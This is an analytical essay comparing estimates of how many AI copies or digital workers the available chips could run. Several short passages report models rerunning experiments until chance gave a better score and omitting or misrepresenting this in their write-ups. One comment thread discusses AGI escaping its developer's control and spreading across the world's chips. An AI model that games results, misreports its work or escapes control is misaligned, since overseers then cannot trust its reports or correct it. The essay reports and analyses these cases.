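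Method 1 keeps the ratio between training compute and the compute needed to generate a token fixed at its value for an existing model. GPT-3 took about 900 billion times as many operations to train as it takes to generate a token. With the ratio fixed, the population is the same for every size of training run. Stewart Hunter and Taylor found this result curious and called the method their least appealing. The result follows from the formula for copies, in which a fixed ratio means a fixed amount of training text, here GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The 2030 model would have about 100 quadrillion parameters but would have been trained on a fiftieth as much text as Llama 3, so the low totals deserve very little weight. The post lists GPT-4's ratio as 59.7 billion when it should be about 6 trillion, but the populations it gives for GPT-4 are correct. If GPT-4 activates only a tenth of its parameters,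 the total based on it rises from 52,000 to 518,000.

Method 2 estimates the number of workers from ChatGPT's usage. Stewart Hunter and Taylor doubled a 2023 SemiAnalysis estimate of ChatGPT's traffic to 26 million daily users, each receiving 15 responses of 2,000 tokens. That comes to 9 million tokens a second, or 675,000 workers. They then multiplied this population by the growth in training compute since GPT-4, which gives 125 million workers in 2027 and 6.1 billion in 2030. Their table labels the populations for 2033 and 2034 a year late, as 2034 and 2035.

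The brain method divides each year's computing speed by Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which gives 28,000 workers in 2025, 449,000 in 2027 and 22 million in 2030. One sentence in the post gives the brain estimate as "10e15", which is ten times too high, but the calculation uses the right value.

Method 4 divides Todd's figure of 256 tokens a second for GPT-4 on an H100 by 100, which gives 2.56 tokens a second per chip. The division assumes that a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute would have 100 times its parameters. Todd thought future chips might reach 50% of their theoretical maximum output instead of 15%, which would raise the population from 19.6 million to 65 million.

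Most of the disagreement between these methods comes from how much they assume compute per token grows as training compute grows. Training compute rises about 9,000-fold between GPT-4 and the 2030 model. Compute per token rises by the same factor in method 1, by its square root (about 100-fold) in method 4, and not at all in method 2. The choice of human token rate matters less, changing the answer by a factor of 11.5. Davidson's forecast uses the same square-root rule as method 4, and Aschenbrenner's assumes constant compute per token. List prices since 2024 fit Aschenbrenner's assumption better, although they also reflect changes in chips and profit margins.

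Method 5 allows for a model that uses tokens less efficiently than a person does. Stewart Hunter and Taylor defined "capabilities per token" as 1 when a model needs as many tokens as a person for the same work, 0.1 when it needs ten times as many, and so on down to 0.00001. Their printed formula divides by this number, which would make a less capable model's population larger, but their tables correctly multiply by it. At 0.001, the 2030 population falls to about 21,000 under the brain method and 49,500 under the chip method (using human reading speed). Even these totals are comparable with the human workforce in AI research, which Stewart Hunter and Taylor estimated at between 1,000 and a few tens of thousands.

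The lowest values look too pessimistic for software work. GPT-5's token use on hour-long tasks corresponds to capabilities per token of about 0.03 to 0.3, though research that lasts for months might require far more tokens. Davidson pointed out that a developer could reach human-level performance early by using a huge amount of computing for each AI worker, and the first AI workforce would then be smaller than the human one. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* replied that such a system would soon find ways to run on less computing, perhaps within days.

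Stewart Hunter and Taylor concluded that the first population would probably lie between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods giving results towards the upper end. They also averaged every estimate from methods 1 to 4 across all years, which gave 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest values. Neither average is much use as a forecast, because both combine different years and contradictory methods. Multipliers for round-the-clock work (3), several competing AGI projects (4) and switching all training chips to inference (2) raise the 61 million to 1.5 billion. Only the switch to inference increases the labour that one company's chips can do, since round-the-clock work changes the unit of counting and the other projects would have their own chips.

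### One cluster or most of the world's chips

In a comment on the post, Byrnes objected that a single training cluster is usually the wrong stock of chips to count. He argued that AGI would be running on most of the world's computing hardware within months. The model might escape its developer's control, somebody might steal or leak it, or competitors might build their own. Even if none of these happened, the developer could rent more chips. A company whose AI can do any remote job earns more from a chip than other customers can, so it can outbid them and use the profits to rent still more. Karnofsky had made a similar point in 2022, treating the training cluster as a starting point from which the number of copies could quickly grow into the billions.

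Stewart Hunter and Taylor had defended their choice by arguing that rival companies would compete for the available chips, and that a government project would avoid outside hardware for security reasons. Byrnes agreed that a sufficiently cautious government might do so, but thought the competition argument failed, because if two companies both have AGI and bid for the same cloud provider's chips, the chips will run AGI whichever company wins.

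In reply, the authors argued that long-term contracts would tie up part of the world's computing capacity and that it was unclear how fast a developer could get more. They expected only a few companies near the frontier, so counting rivals would increase the total by a modest factor. They also thought AI might stay near human level for some time, for example because of a technical plateau, a government pause or a war that disrupted chip supply. Byrnes answered that most of these events would slow the development of better models but wouldn't stop existing models from spreading to existing chips. The authors conceded part of this but still held that a barely human-level system would be less likely to escape and that a pause might restrain competitors too.

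Byrnes's argument is stronger for the long run, and the paper's for the first few months. If the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 averaged one H100e each, moving from OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e to the whole world's stock would multiply the number of AI copies by a little over ten, but leave the number of researchers per chip unchanged. In Byrnes's rental scenario, the company pays for its extra chips by selling the copies' labour, so many of the additional copies would be working for customers rather than doing AI research.

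## An estimate from memory bandwidth: AI 2027

A chip's output can be calculated more directly from its hardware than from token prices or training runs, by dividing the speed at which it reads from memory by the amount of data it has to read for each token. Dean used this method in the supplement to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027.

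The table below gives Dean's forecast for the leading company. The last two columns are derived from it using Dean's figure for the speed of human thought, 10 words (about 13.3 tokens) a second.

| Quarter of 2027 | H100e running researchers | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Model size (parameters) | Copies per H100e | Researcher-equivalents per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 0.75 | 12.9 |
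| Second | 600,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 0.67 | 14.5 |
| Third | 800,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 0.63 | 16.9 |
| Fourth | 1 million | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 0.60 | 19.4 |

A copy producing 230 tokens a second works at 17 times human speed, which Dean rounded to 20. Without the rounding, the workforce grows from 5.2 million to 19 million researcher-equivalents over the year.

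The first-quarter ratio of 12.9 researchers per H100e is close to the 17.6 implied by Aschenbrenner's prices only because two differences nearly cancel. Dean assumes that chips produce about six times as many tokens as Aschenbrenner's prices imply, and that humans think eight times as fast as Aschenbrenner assumes. If humans think at Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, Dean's hardware would run 103 researchers per H100e, or 21 at Epoch AI's rate of 500.

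### The chips and the model

The chips in the table are 6% of the company's total, which Dean expected to average 7 million H100e in early 2027 and 15 million at the end of the year. Dean guessed that OpenAI gave 1% of its chips to AI research assistants in 2024 and expected the share to reach 4% in 2026. The share for experiments grows faster, from 4% in 2024 to 14% in early 2027 and 35% in the last quarter of that year. By then the company has almost six chips running experiments for every chip running AI researchers.

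Dean called this division of the chips a best guess and was more confident in the calculation of how many copies the chips could run. An error in the share given to researchers changes the total number of researchers but not the number per research chip. If the company gave half its chips to researchers, as Aschenbrenner assumed, it could run about 2.6 million copies in early 2027.

The hardware is also partly hypothetical. Dean assumed that the company would design its own inference chip, with as much silicon as 60 H100s and the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s. Each chip costs $600,000 and has 17.8 terabytes of memory, which it reads at 720 terabytes a second. The company runs its researchers on 4,000 of these chips ($2.4 billion) in early 2027 and 10,000 ($6 billion) by the end of the year.

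This design has unusually fast memory for its arithmetic speed. It reads 7.2 terabytes a second per H100e, while a real H100 reads 3.35. Nvidia's B200 reads 8 but counts as about 2.5 H100e, so it reads only 3.2 per H100e. If the company had to use B200s, the first-quarter ratio would fall from 12.9 to about 6.

Bandwidth is of little use without enough memory to hold the model. The Cerebras WSE-3, a chip the size of a silicon wafer, reads its memory at 21,000 terabytes a second but can store only 44 gigabytes. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes at 4-bit precision (half a byte per parameter), so one copy would need 114 of these chips. At Dean's price of $2 million to $3 million each, they would cost at least $228 million.

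Dean estimated the model's size from its training compute, about 1,000 times GPT-4's. Dean started with 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o, a later and cheaper OpenAI model, and multiplied by the square root of 1,000. This gives 6.3 trillion, but Dean used 10 trillion. Better algorithms then shrink the model to 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027, even as it becomes more capable. Dean thought a model this small was possible because the human brain might have the equivalent of only about 1 trillion parameters.

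### From 1,000 chips to a number of copies

To produce one more token for every text in a batch, a chip reads the model's parameters once and each text's KV cache. Dean worked out two extreme ways of using 1,000 of the imagined chips.

The first maximises the number of copies by putting all the parameters on every chip. They take 5 of the chip's 17.8 terabytes, and Dean set aside 1.8 for other purposes, leaving 11 for the cache. A text of 20,000 tokens needs 25 gigabytes of cache, so 440 texts fit. Each step reads 16 terabytes, which the chip can do 45 times a second. The 1,000 chips therefore run 440,000 copies, each at a little over three times human speed.

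The second maximises speed. Ten chips share one set of parameters and run only 10 copies. Together the chips can read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each step reads about 5.3 terabytes, so every copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second, or 100 times human speed. The 1,000 chips therefore run only 1,000 copies.

Both results come from one formula, in which n is the number of chips sharing a set of parameters and b is the number of texts they serve:

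tokens per second per copy = 720 × n ÷ (5 + 0.025 × b)

Dean chose a point between the extremes but did not state how many chips would share each set of parameters. Groups of four reproduce the first-quarter figures. The 4,000 chips then form 1,000 groups, each serving 300 texts, for a total of 300,000 copies. Each group reads 5 terabytes of parameters and 7.5 terabytes of cache per step at 2,880 terabytes a second, so each copy runs at 230 tokens a second. Groups of six serving 400 texts each give 288 tokens a second, almost exactly the second-quarter figure.

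The next table applies the formula to 1,000 chips, or 100,000 H100e.

| Chips per group | Texts per group | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Researcher-equivalents per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 300 | 75,000 | 230 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 960 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.0 |

The first fivefold increase in speed reduces total output by only 13%, while by Steinhardt's rule the loss would be more than half. His rule starts from chips that are already doing as much arithmetic as they can, but Dean's chips spend most of their time reading caches, and the amount of cache to read for each token is the same however many chips share the work. The last increase in speed reduces total output sharply because the chips read all 5 terabytes of parameters to produce just 10 tokens.

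Dean's formula leaves out the time that chips spend exchanging results. Dean acknowledged this but was fairly confident that it would not change the trade-off much, which seems reasonable for the first-quarter figures. Dean's model has 250 layers, and chips that split a model this way commonly exchange results twice per layer. At 230 tokens a second, they have about 8.7 microseconds for each exchange and the work that precedes it. At the fast extreme of 1,350 tokens a second, they have only 1.5 microseconds. That is as long as the delay Steinhardt estimated for A100s, so this speed would need much better connections between chips.

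Dean assumed that the company would value speed and the number of copies about equally in 2027, then shift towards speed in 2028 as extra copies became less useful. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* raises the related concern that limits on how much research can be done in parallel could slow progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

### How much memory each text needs

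The 25 gigabytes per text depends on an assumption that Dean stated only in a footnote. The main text gives a length of 20,000 tokens, 250 layers and 50,000 dimensions (the numbers the model uses to represent each token in a layer). The cache stores two sets of these numbers, called keys and values, at half a byte per number:

20,000 × 250 × 50,000 × 2 × 0.5 bytes = 250 gigabytes

The footnote multiplies the cache by 0.1 to allow for grouped-query attention. Attention makes many comparisons in parallel, and this technique lets several of them share the same stored keys and values. Without the saving, only 44 texts would fit on a chip instead of 440, and the company could run 30,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, or 1.3 researcher-equivalents per H100e.

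Open models were already saving this much when Dean was writing. Llama-3-70B uses grouped-query attention to shrink its cache eightfold. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses a different technique and stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. Dean's formula without compression would give 14,336 for a model of its dimensions, about 25 times as many.

The 4-bit cache is a separate assumption. Singh's figure for Llama's cache is for 16-bit numbers, which take four times as much space. If Dean's model needed an 8-bit cache to process text accurately, each cache would double in size and the number of copies running at 230 tokens a second would halve to 150,000.

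The length of the text is probably a bigger problem, since 20,000 tokens is only about 15,000 words. With 128,000 tokens per text, each cache grows to 160 gigabytes, and the company can run 47,000 copies at the same speed, or 2 researcher-equivalents per H100e. Dean also counted only the time spent producing tokens, while Epoch AI's model of inference includes the time spent processing the input.

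An apparent error in the chip's specification matters less. Dean described its memory as 360 stacks of 24 gigabytes, which is 8.6 terabytes, about half the 17.8 terabytes used in the calculation. The smaller figure lowers the many-copies extreme from 440 texts per chip to about 74. But the first-quarter forecast would still fit, because it uses only 12.5 terabytes for parameters and caches, and a group of four chips would have 35.

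### Whether the chips can do the arithmetic

Dean calculated only the reading time in Erdil's formula, but for the largest model the arithmetic is also a constraint.

If the model is dense, it uses all 10 trillion parameters for every token, so each token takes 20 trillion operations. In the first quarter, each H100e produces about 172 tokens a second, which requires 3,450 trillion operations a second. If halving the precision doubles an H100's 8-bit speed, its 4-bit limit is about 3,960 trillion, so the forecast requires 87% utilisation. At 30%, the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI, each H100e would run about 4.5 researcher-equivalents instead of 12.9.

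However, Dean's 10 trillion is a "dense-equivalent" size, chosen to represent the resources needed to run models that activate only some of their parameters. Dean's example has 20 trillion parameters in total and activates 2.5 trillion for each token, so it needs a quarter of the arithmetic of a dense 10-trillion-parameter model. But the 300 texts in a batch would together use nearly all the parameters, so the chips would have to read 10 terabytes of parameters at each step instead of 5. Each copy slows from 230 to 165 tokens a second, and an H100e runs about 9 researcher-equivalents at 16% utilisation. Dean's first-quarter estimate is therefore roughly 40% too high for such a model, a small error compared with the effect of longer texts.

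### The project's other figures

Dean's summary and the scenario give different numbers of copies from the quarterly forecast. The next table compares them by total output.

| Source and date in 2027 | Copies | Multiple of human speed | Researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast, first quarter | 300,000 | 17 | 5.2 million |
| Scenario, March | 200,000 | 30 | 6 million |
| Dean's forecast, third quarter | 500,000 | 27 | 13.5 million |
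| Scenario, September | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million |
| Dean's forecast, fourth quarter | 600,000 | 32 | 19 million |
| Dean's summary, end of year | 1 million | 50 | 50 million |

The scenario has fewer, faster copies than the quarterly forecast, but its totals for March and September are within about 16% of Dean's. Dean's formula would give the scenario's 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed if the chips were in groups of nine.

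The summary is harder to reconcile. It uses the same 6% of the company's chips as the fourth-quarter forecast but gets 2.6 times as much work from them, or 50 researcher-equivalents per H100e. With 25 gigabytes of cache per text, 10,000 chips could run a million copies at only about 21 times human speed. Reaching 50 times human speed would require shrinking the cache to about 10 gigabytes.

That could happen if the cache shrank along with the model. A model with a fifth as many parameters would normally have fewer layers and dimensions. If both fell in the same proportion, each text would need about 8.6 gigabytes, and the million copies could run at 57 times human speed. The quarterly forecast appears to leave the cache at its original size, since 25 gigabytes per text gives 450 tokens a second in the last quarter, close to Dean's 430. Dean did not explain the difference, so this is only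 a possible reason. If it is right, the fourth-quarter ratio of 19 is too low for a model of 2 trillion parameters.

### Counting in "best human coders"

The scenario also adjusts for quality. In March 2027, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 coders as good as the best human, each working at 30 times normal speed, which makes four copies per coder. But *AI 2027* says in a footnote that each automated coder uses the equivalent of roughly eight copies, some of them perhaps smaller models that handle parts of the task. At that ratio, the 200,000 copies would be equivalent to 25,000 such coders.

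Adjusted for speed, 50,000 coders do the work of 1.5 million top human coders, or 3.75 per H100e, and 25,000 do half as much. These figures can't be compared directly with the 12.9 ordinary researchers in Dean's forecast. A top coder may be worth several average ones, but Agent-3 is weaker at judging which experiments are worth running (research taste), and OpenBrain still needs people for that in March.

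By September, the copies-per-coder discount no longer applies, because a single copy of the next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human even when running at human speed. The 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed are therefore worth at least 15 million of the best researchers, or about 19 per H100e. The number of top-quality workers per chip rises 5- to 10-fold in six months, mostly because the model improves rather than because the chips produce more tokens.

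The number of copies in the scenario is also an average. According to another footnote in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Agent-3 decides how much computing to use for each task. It can think for longer, make several attempts and keep the best, or start more copies of itself. On a difficult problem, hundreds of copies might together do the work of one researcher.

A copy running at human speed may also do less research than a human. Dean puts a human at 48,000 tokens an hour, but GPT-5 typically used at least about twice that on hour-long software tasks. Using GPT-5's usage as the human token rate lowers Dean's first-quarter ratio from 12.9 to between 0.6 and 6.

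A commenter on the LessWrong post *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* made a similar comparison using an Anthropic experiment with automated AI safety researchers. Anthropic spent about $22 per researcher-hour, which would buy at most about a million output tokens at the price of its Opus 4.6 model. A person thinking at Dean's rate would need about 21 hours, or more than two and a half working days, to produce that many. An automated researcher would therefore have to do that much human work every hour to justify Dean's way of counting.

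### Revisions since publication

The authors have since revised their dates, but the notes they added to the scenario during 2025 don't change the calculation of how many copies the chips can run. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model did. Their next scenario, *AI 2040*, puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do not intervene to delay it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

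The first AI workforce would probably be larger if the company got its 10-trillion-parameter model in 2030 instead of 2027, because it would have had three more years to buy chips and memory would probably be faster. The estimate of 300,000 copies is for the hardware of early 2027, so it doesn't apply unchanged to later years.

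## An estimate from tokens used and tasks done: Epoch AI, 2025

In October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Their estimate is for GPT-5 on the chips OpenAI had at the time, whereas Aschenbrenner and Dean were forecasting models and chips that did not exist yet. Denain and colleagues divided the number of tokens OpenAI's chips produced in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

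A digital worker in this sense matches a person only on tasks that GPT-5 can do. Epoch AI counted workers in general rather than researchers, and did not claim that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. But it noted that moving the digital workers into AI research could greatly speed up AI progress, since the leading AI companies together employed only about 10,000 people.

### Two routes to 19 trillion tokens a day

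Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of them, about 480,000, for inference. At the H100's full 8-bit speed, those chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch assumed utilisation of 5% to 30%, based partly on its estimates for the open models Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, which lowers the total to roughly 10²⁵. It guessed that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing the daily total by the operations per token gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch rounded to 10 to 100 trillion.

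Epoch AI also estimated daily token use from ChatGPT's traffic, which grew from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. At the same growth rate, it would reach about 4 billion by September 2025. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for customers whose own software uses OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) gives 20 trillion.

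Message length is the weakest input in the traffic calculation. The average of 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, much longer than a typical chatbot answer, so it makes sense only if it includes a lot of hidden reasoning. Stewart Hunter and Taylor assumed 2,000 tokens for ChatGPT's responses in 2023, which would halve the total to 10 trillion.

Epoch AI combined the two calculations into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. As a check, it compared this with the 980 trillion tokens that Google's models reportedly processed in July 2025. It gave Google's figure as 35 trillion a day, although dividing by 31 days gives 32 trillion. Google's total may include input as well as output tokens, so the comparison supports little more than the estimate's order of magnitude.

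Nineteen trillion tokens a day from 480,000 H100e works out to 458 tokens a second per H100e. That is about 16 times the throughput implied by Aschenbrenner's prices and nearly three times Dean's. But Denain and colleagues estimated fewer workers per chip, because they assumed that each worker needs far more tokens.

### How many tokens make a working day

A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives about 80 million workers. Epoch AI did not rely on this figure alone, because it is only right if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

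The alternative estimate starts from GPT-5 using 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. The tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that times people on work such as debugging a program and gives the same work to AI models. Eight hours of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would do a day's work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

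The table converts each rate to workers per H100e, counting only the 480,000 H100e that OpenAI used for inference. The last column is for workers who run around the clock, like those in Aschenbrenner's and Dean's estimates.

| Human token rate | Tokens per eight-hour day | Digital workers | Eight-hour workers per H100e | Round-the-clock workers per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of thought | 240,000 | 80 million | 165 | 55 |
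| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million | 49 | 16 |
| Published median | 2.7 million (implied) | 7 million | 15 | 4.9 |
| METR tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million | 4.9 | 1.6 |

On a round-the-clock basis, the published median is 4.9 workers per H100e, compared with 17.6 for Aschenbrenner and 12.9 for Dean. Denain and colleagues would have got 34 if they had used Dean's human token rate of 13.3 tokens a second.

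The result depends more on the assumed human token rate than on the number of chips. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's stock, 800,000 to 1.4 million H100e, changes the result by a factor of 1.75. Uncertainty about utilisation and model size widens the range for daily tokens to a factor of ten, though message counts help narrow it. The human token rates range from 30,000 to 1 million tokens an hour, a factor of 33, and Epoch AI had no comparable way to check which was right.

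No single number of tokens per hour of human work could be right for all kinds of work. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Suppose a translator spends an hour on a 500-word page. At the pace of human thought, that hour corresponds to 30,000 tokens, but the translation itself takes fewer than 700 tokens. If GPT-5 wrote nothing else, one H100e could do the work of about 2,500 translators. A research project with many dead ends might need more tokens per hour of human work than any of the METR tasks.

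The 90% interval, from 0.8 to 625 eight-hour workers per H100e, allows for some of this. If the chips produce 19 trillion tokens a day, the low end means each worker uses about 48 million tokens a day, six times the most that the METR tasks imply.

### Seven million or tens of millions

The estimate of 7 million combines both human token rates, but it is close to what the METR tasks give on their own. The geometric mean of 2.4 million and 24 million is 7.6 million. Averaging that in the same way with the 80 million based on the pace of thought would raise the estimate to roughly 25 million.

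The original estimate was probably at least that high. An archived copy of Epoch AI's abstract, dated 3 October 2025, gives "tens of millions" of digital workers. A comparison in the post itself also points to a higher number. Epoch AI divides OpenAI's computing power by Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, to get about 100,000 workers, and describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. That would make the estimate 50 million, whereas seven million is only 70 times 100,000. Epoch AI most likely lowered its headline figure after publication and left the comparison unchanged, but this is an inference, since the post has no correction notice.

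Even a ratio of 70 overstates the gap, because the brain calculation counts workers who run 24 hours a day. The 7 million eight-hour workers are equivalent to 2.3 million of these, about 20 times the brain calculation's unrounded result of 116,000.

The remaining gap exists because GPT-5 does little arithmetic per token. Producing tokens at the pace of human thought takes it 0.8 to 5 trillion operations a second, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than Carlsmith's figure. GPT-5 uses more tokens than a person on the METR tasks, which offsets part of this difference.

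### Half a chip-hour for an hour of expert work

Casey Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, started from the cost of such tasks. In METR's study, about $80 of model use at API prices completed work that takes people 13 hours, or roughly $6 per human hour. Renting an H100 from AWS cost about twice that per hour. Milkweed concluded that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert labour, on tasks models can already do. By that estimate, one H100 does the work of two experts working around the clock, or six working eight-hour days.

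Milkweed's ratio is within a factor of 2.5 of Epoch AI's, but both calculations use METR's tasks, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Milkweed's ratio also depends on a high hourly chip price. Aschenbrenner's $1 an hour for an A100-equivalent scales to about $3.20 for an H100e. At that price, $6 buys nearly two chip-hours, and each H100 does the work of only about half an expert.

Milkweed also drew on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR gave to AI agents and to paid experts. An eight-hour agent run cost about $123, or $15 an hour, compared with about $1,855 for a human expert. In each run the agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000, a ratio of 58 to 1.

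This much reading makes Epoch AI's estimate less reliable, because its throughput figure reflects a service used mostly for chat. Denain and colleagues acknowledged that long texts would lower utilisation. If an H100e produced only 55 tokens a second, as Epoch AI's 2026 figures imply for very long texts, the same chips would run about 840,000 digital workers instead of 7 million.

Milkweed applied the half-hour ratio to about 4 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate of the Nvidia hardware installed by the end of 2024, and got 8 million workers, or about 1% of the world's 1 billion knowledge workers. If people work eight-hour days, the chips would match 24 million of them, or 2.4%.

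Milkweed expected the share to reach 100% by 2027 if inference costs kept falling at least tenfold a year. A tenfold annual fall would raise the ratio from 2 experts per H100 to 200 in two years. With only the threefold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to better algorithms, the ratio would reach 18.

### Failed attempts and the cost of checking

METR found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would charge for the same task. Chips also spend time on runs that fail. If a model finishes a fraction q of the tasks it attempts, then

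tokens per finished task = tokens per attempt ÷ q

By November 2026, OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026). At that success rate, each finished task takes 2.2 times as many tokens as one attempt, so the estimate of 7 million workers falls to 3.2 million. The agents failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference systems, which would lower the estimate to 1.75 million. These corrections are too small if the agents fail the same tasks on every attempt. They also assume that checking whether an attempt succeeded takes no resources.

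An Epoch AI test called InnovationEval suggests that checking would take substantial resources. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip-hours to invent a better way of refining a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it slowed training, and accounting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

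Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully. If checking an hour of output took ten minutes, 7 million digital workers would need more than a million human checkers.

The test was easier for newer models because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble both finding a new idea and implementing a known one.

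The chip-hours in this test were used for experiments, which needed a lot of computing compared with the labour of running them. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours for a single project. If the chips were H100s, that would supply 6,000 hours of expert work at Milkweed's ratio, or about three working years.

### Whether the work meets a researcher's standard

Epoch AI also gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in five areas including research design and short research reports (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got one attempt per task, without human help, and about the same information a new employee would get.

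*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to people. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying.

Multiplying a number of digital workers by a model's score would give a misleading answer, because a model that scores 65% is not worth 65% of an employee. Hong and colleagues wrote that they would reject or send back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it, so somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. The labour saved can jump once a model's work is good enough to accept. For example, Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first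 try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall ranking of models.

Results on paid freelance work are lower but rising fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find an AI's work on real projects, such as animations or data analyses, at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-5, the model used in the 7 million estimate, scored 1.7%, according to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues.

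Freelance projects represent AI research poorly, because AI research involves more coding and less design. But people still do the open-ended parts of research. In November 2026, the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Epoch AI published a list of over sixty AI research tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, and a digital worker can take over only the tasks with high scores.

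### Faster research and larger bills

Evidence from inside one AI company is more favourable. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised the results. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). It concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research work, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

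A doubling is a large effect, but small compared with the labour that Epoch AI's ratio implies. Even 1% of OpenAI's 1.1 million H100e, the share that Dean guessed for AI research assistants in 2024, would run 160,000 eight-hour digital workers, 16 times the combined staff of the leading AI companies. If Anthropic had anything like that number, either those workers couldn't do most of a researcher's job, as the tests suggest, or extra labour speeds up research much less than proportionally, which could happen if chips for experiments were scarce.

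The amount that researchers spend on agents is also a poor guide to the labour the agents replace, because a researcher who has agents make ten attempts at a problem and keeps one pays for all ten. Udinmwen reported that coding-agent bills for some researchers reach $23,000 a day, and Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists an October 2026 finding that such spending by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. At Milkweed's $6 an hour, $23,000 would buy 3,800 hours of expert work, or a day's work from 480 people. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic spent on its automated safety researchers, it would buy about 1,000 hours, or a day's work from 130 people.

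## An estimate from memory supply: Epoch AI, 2026

In October 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open models. Li counted copies and included the whole industry's chips rather than one company's.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Li worked out how many chips the supply of memory would allow, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run.

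### From memory to chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory that holds a model's parameters and KV caches. Li projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 and converted them into GB300-equivalents. The GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so a billion gigabytes is enough for about 3.5 million chips.

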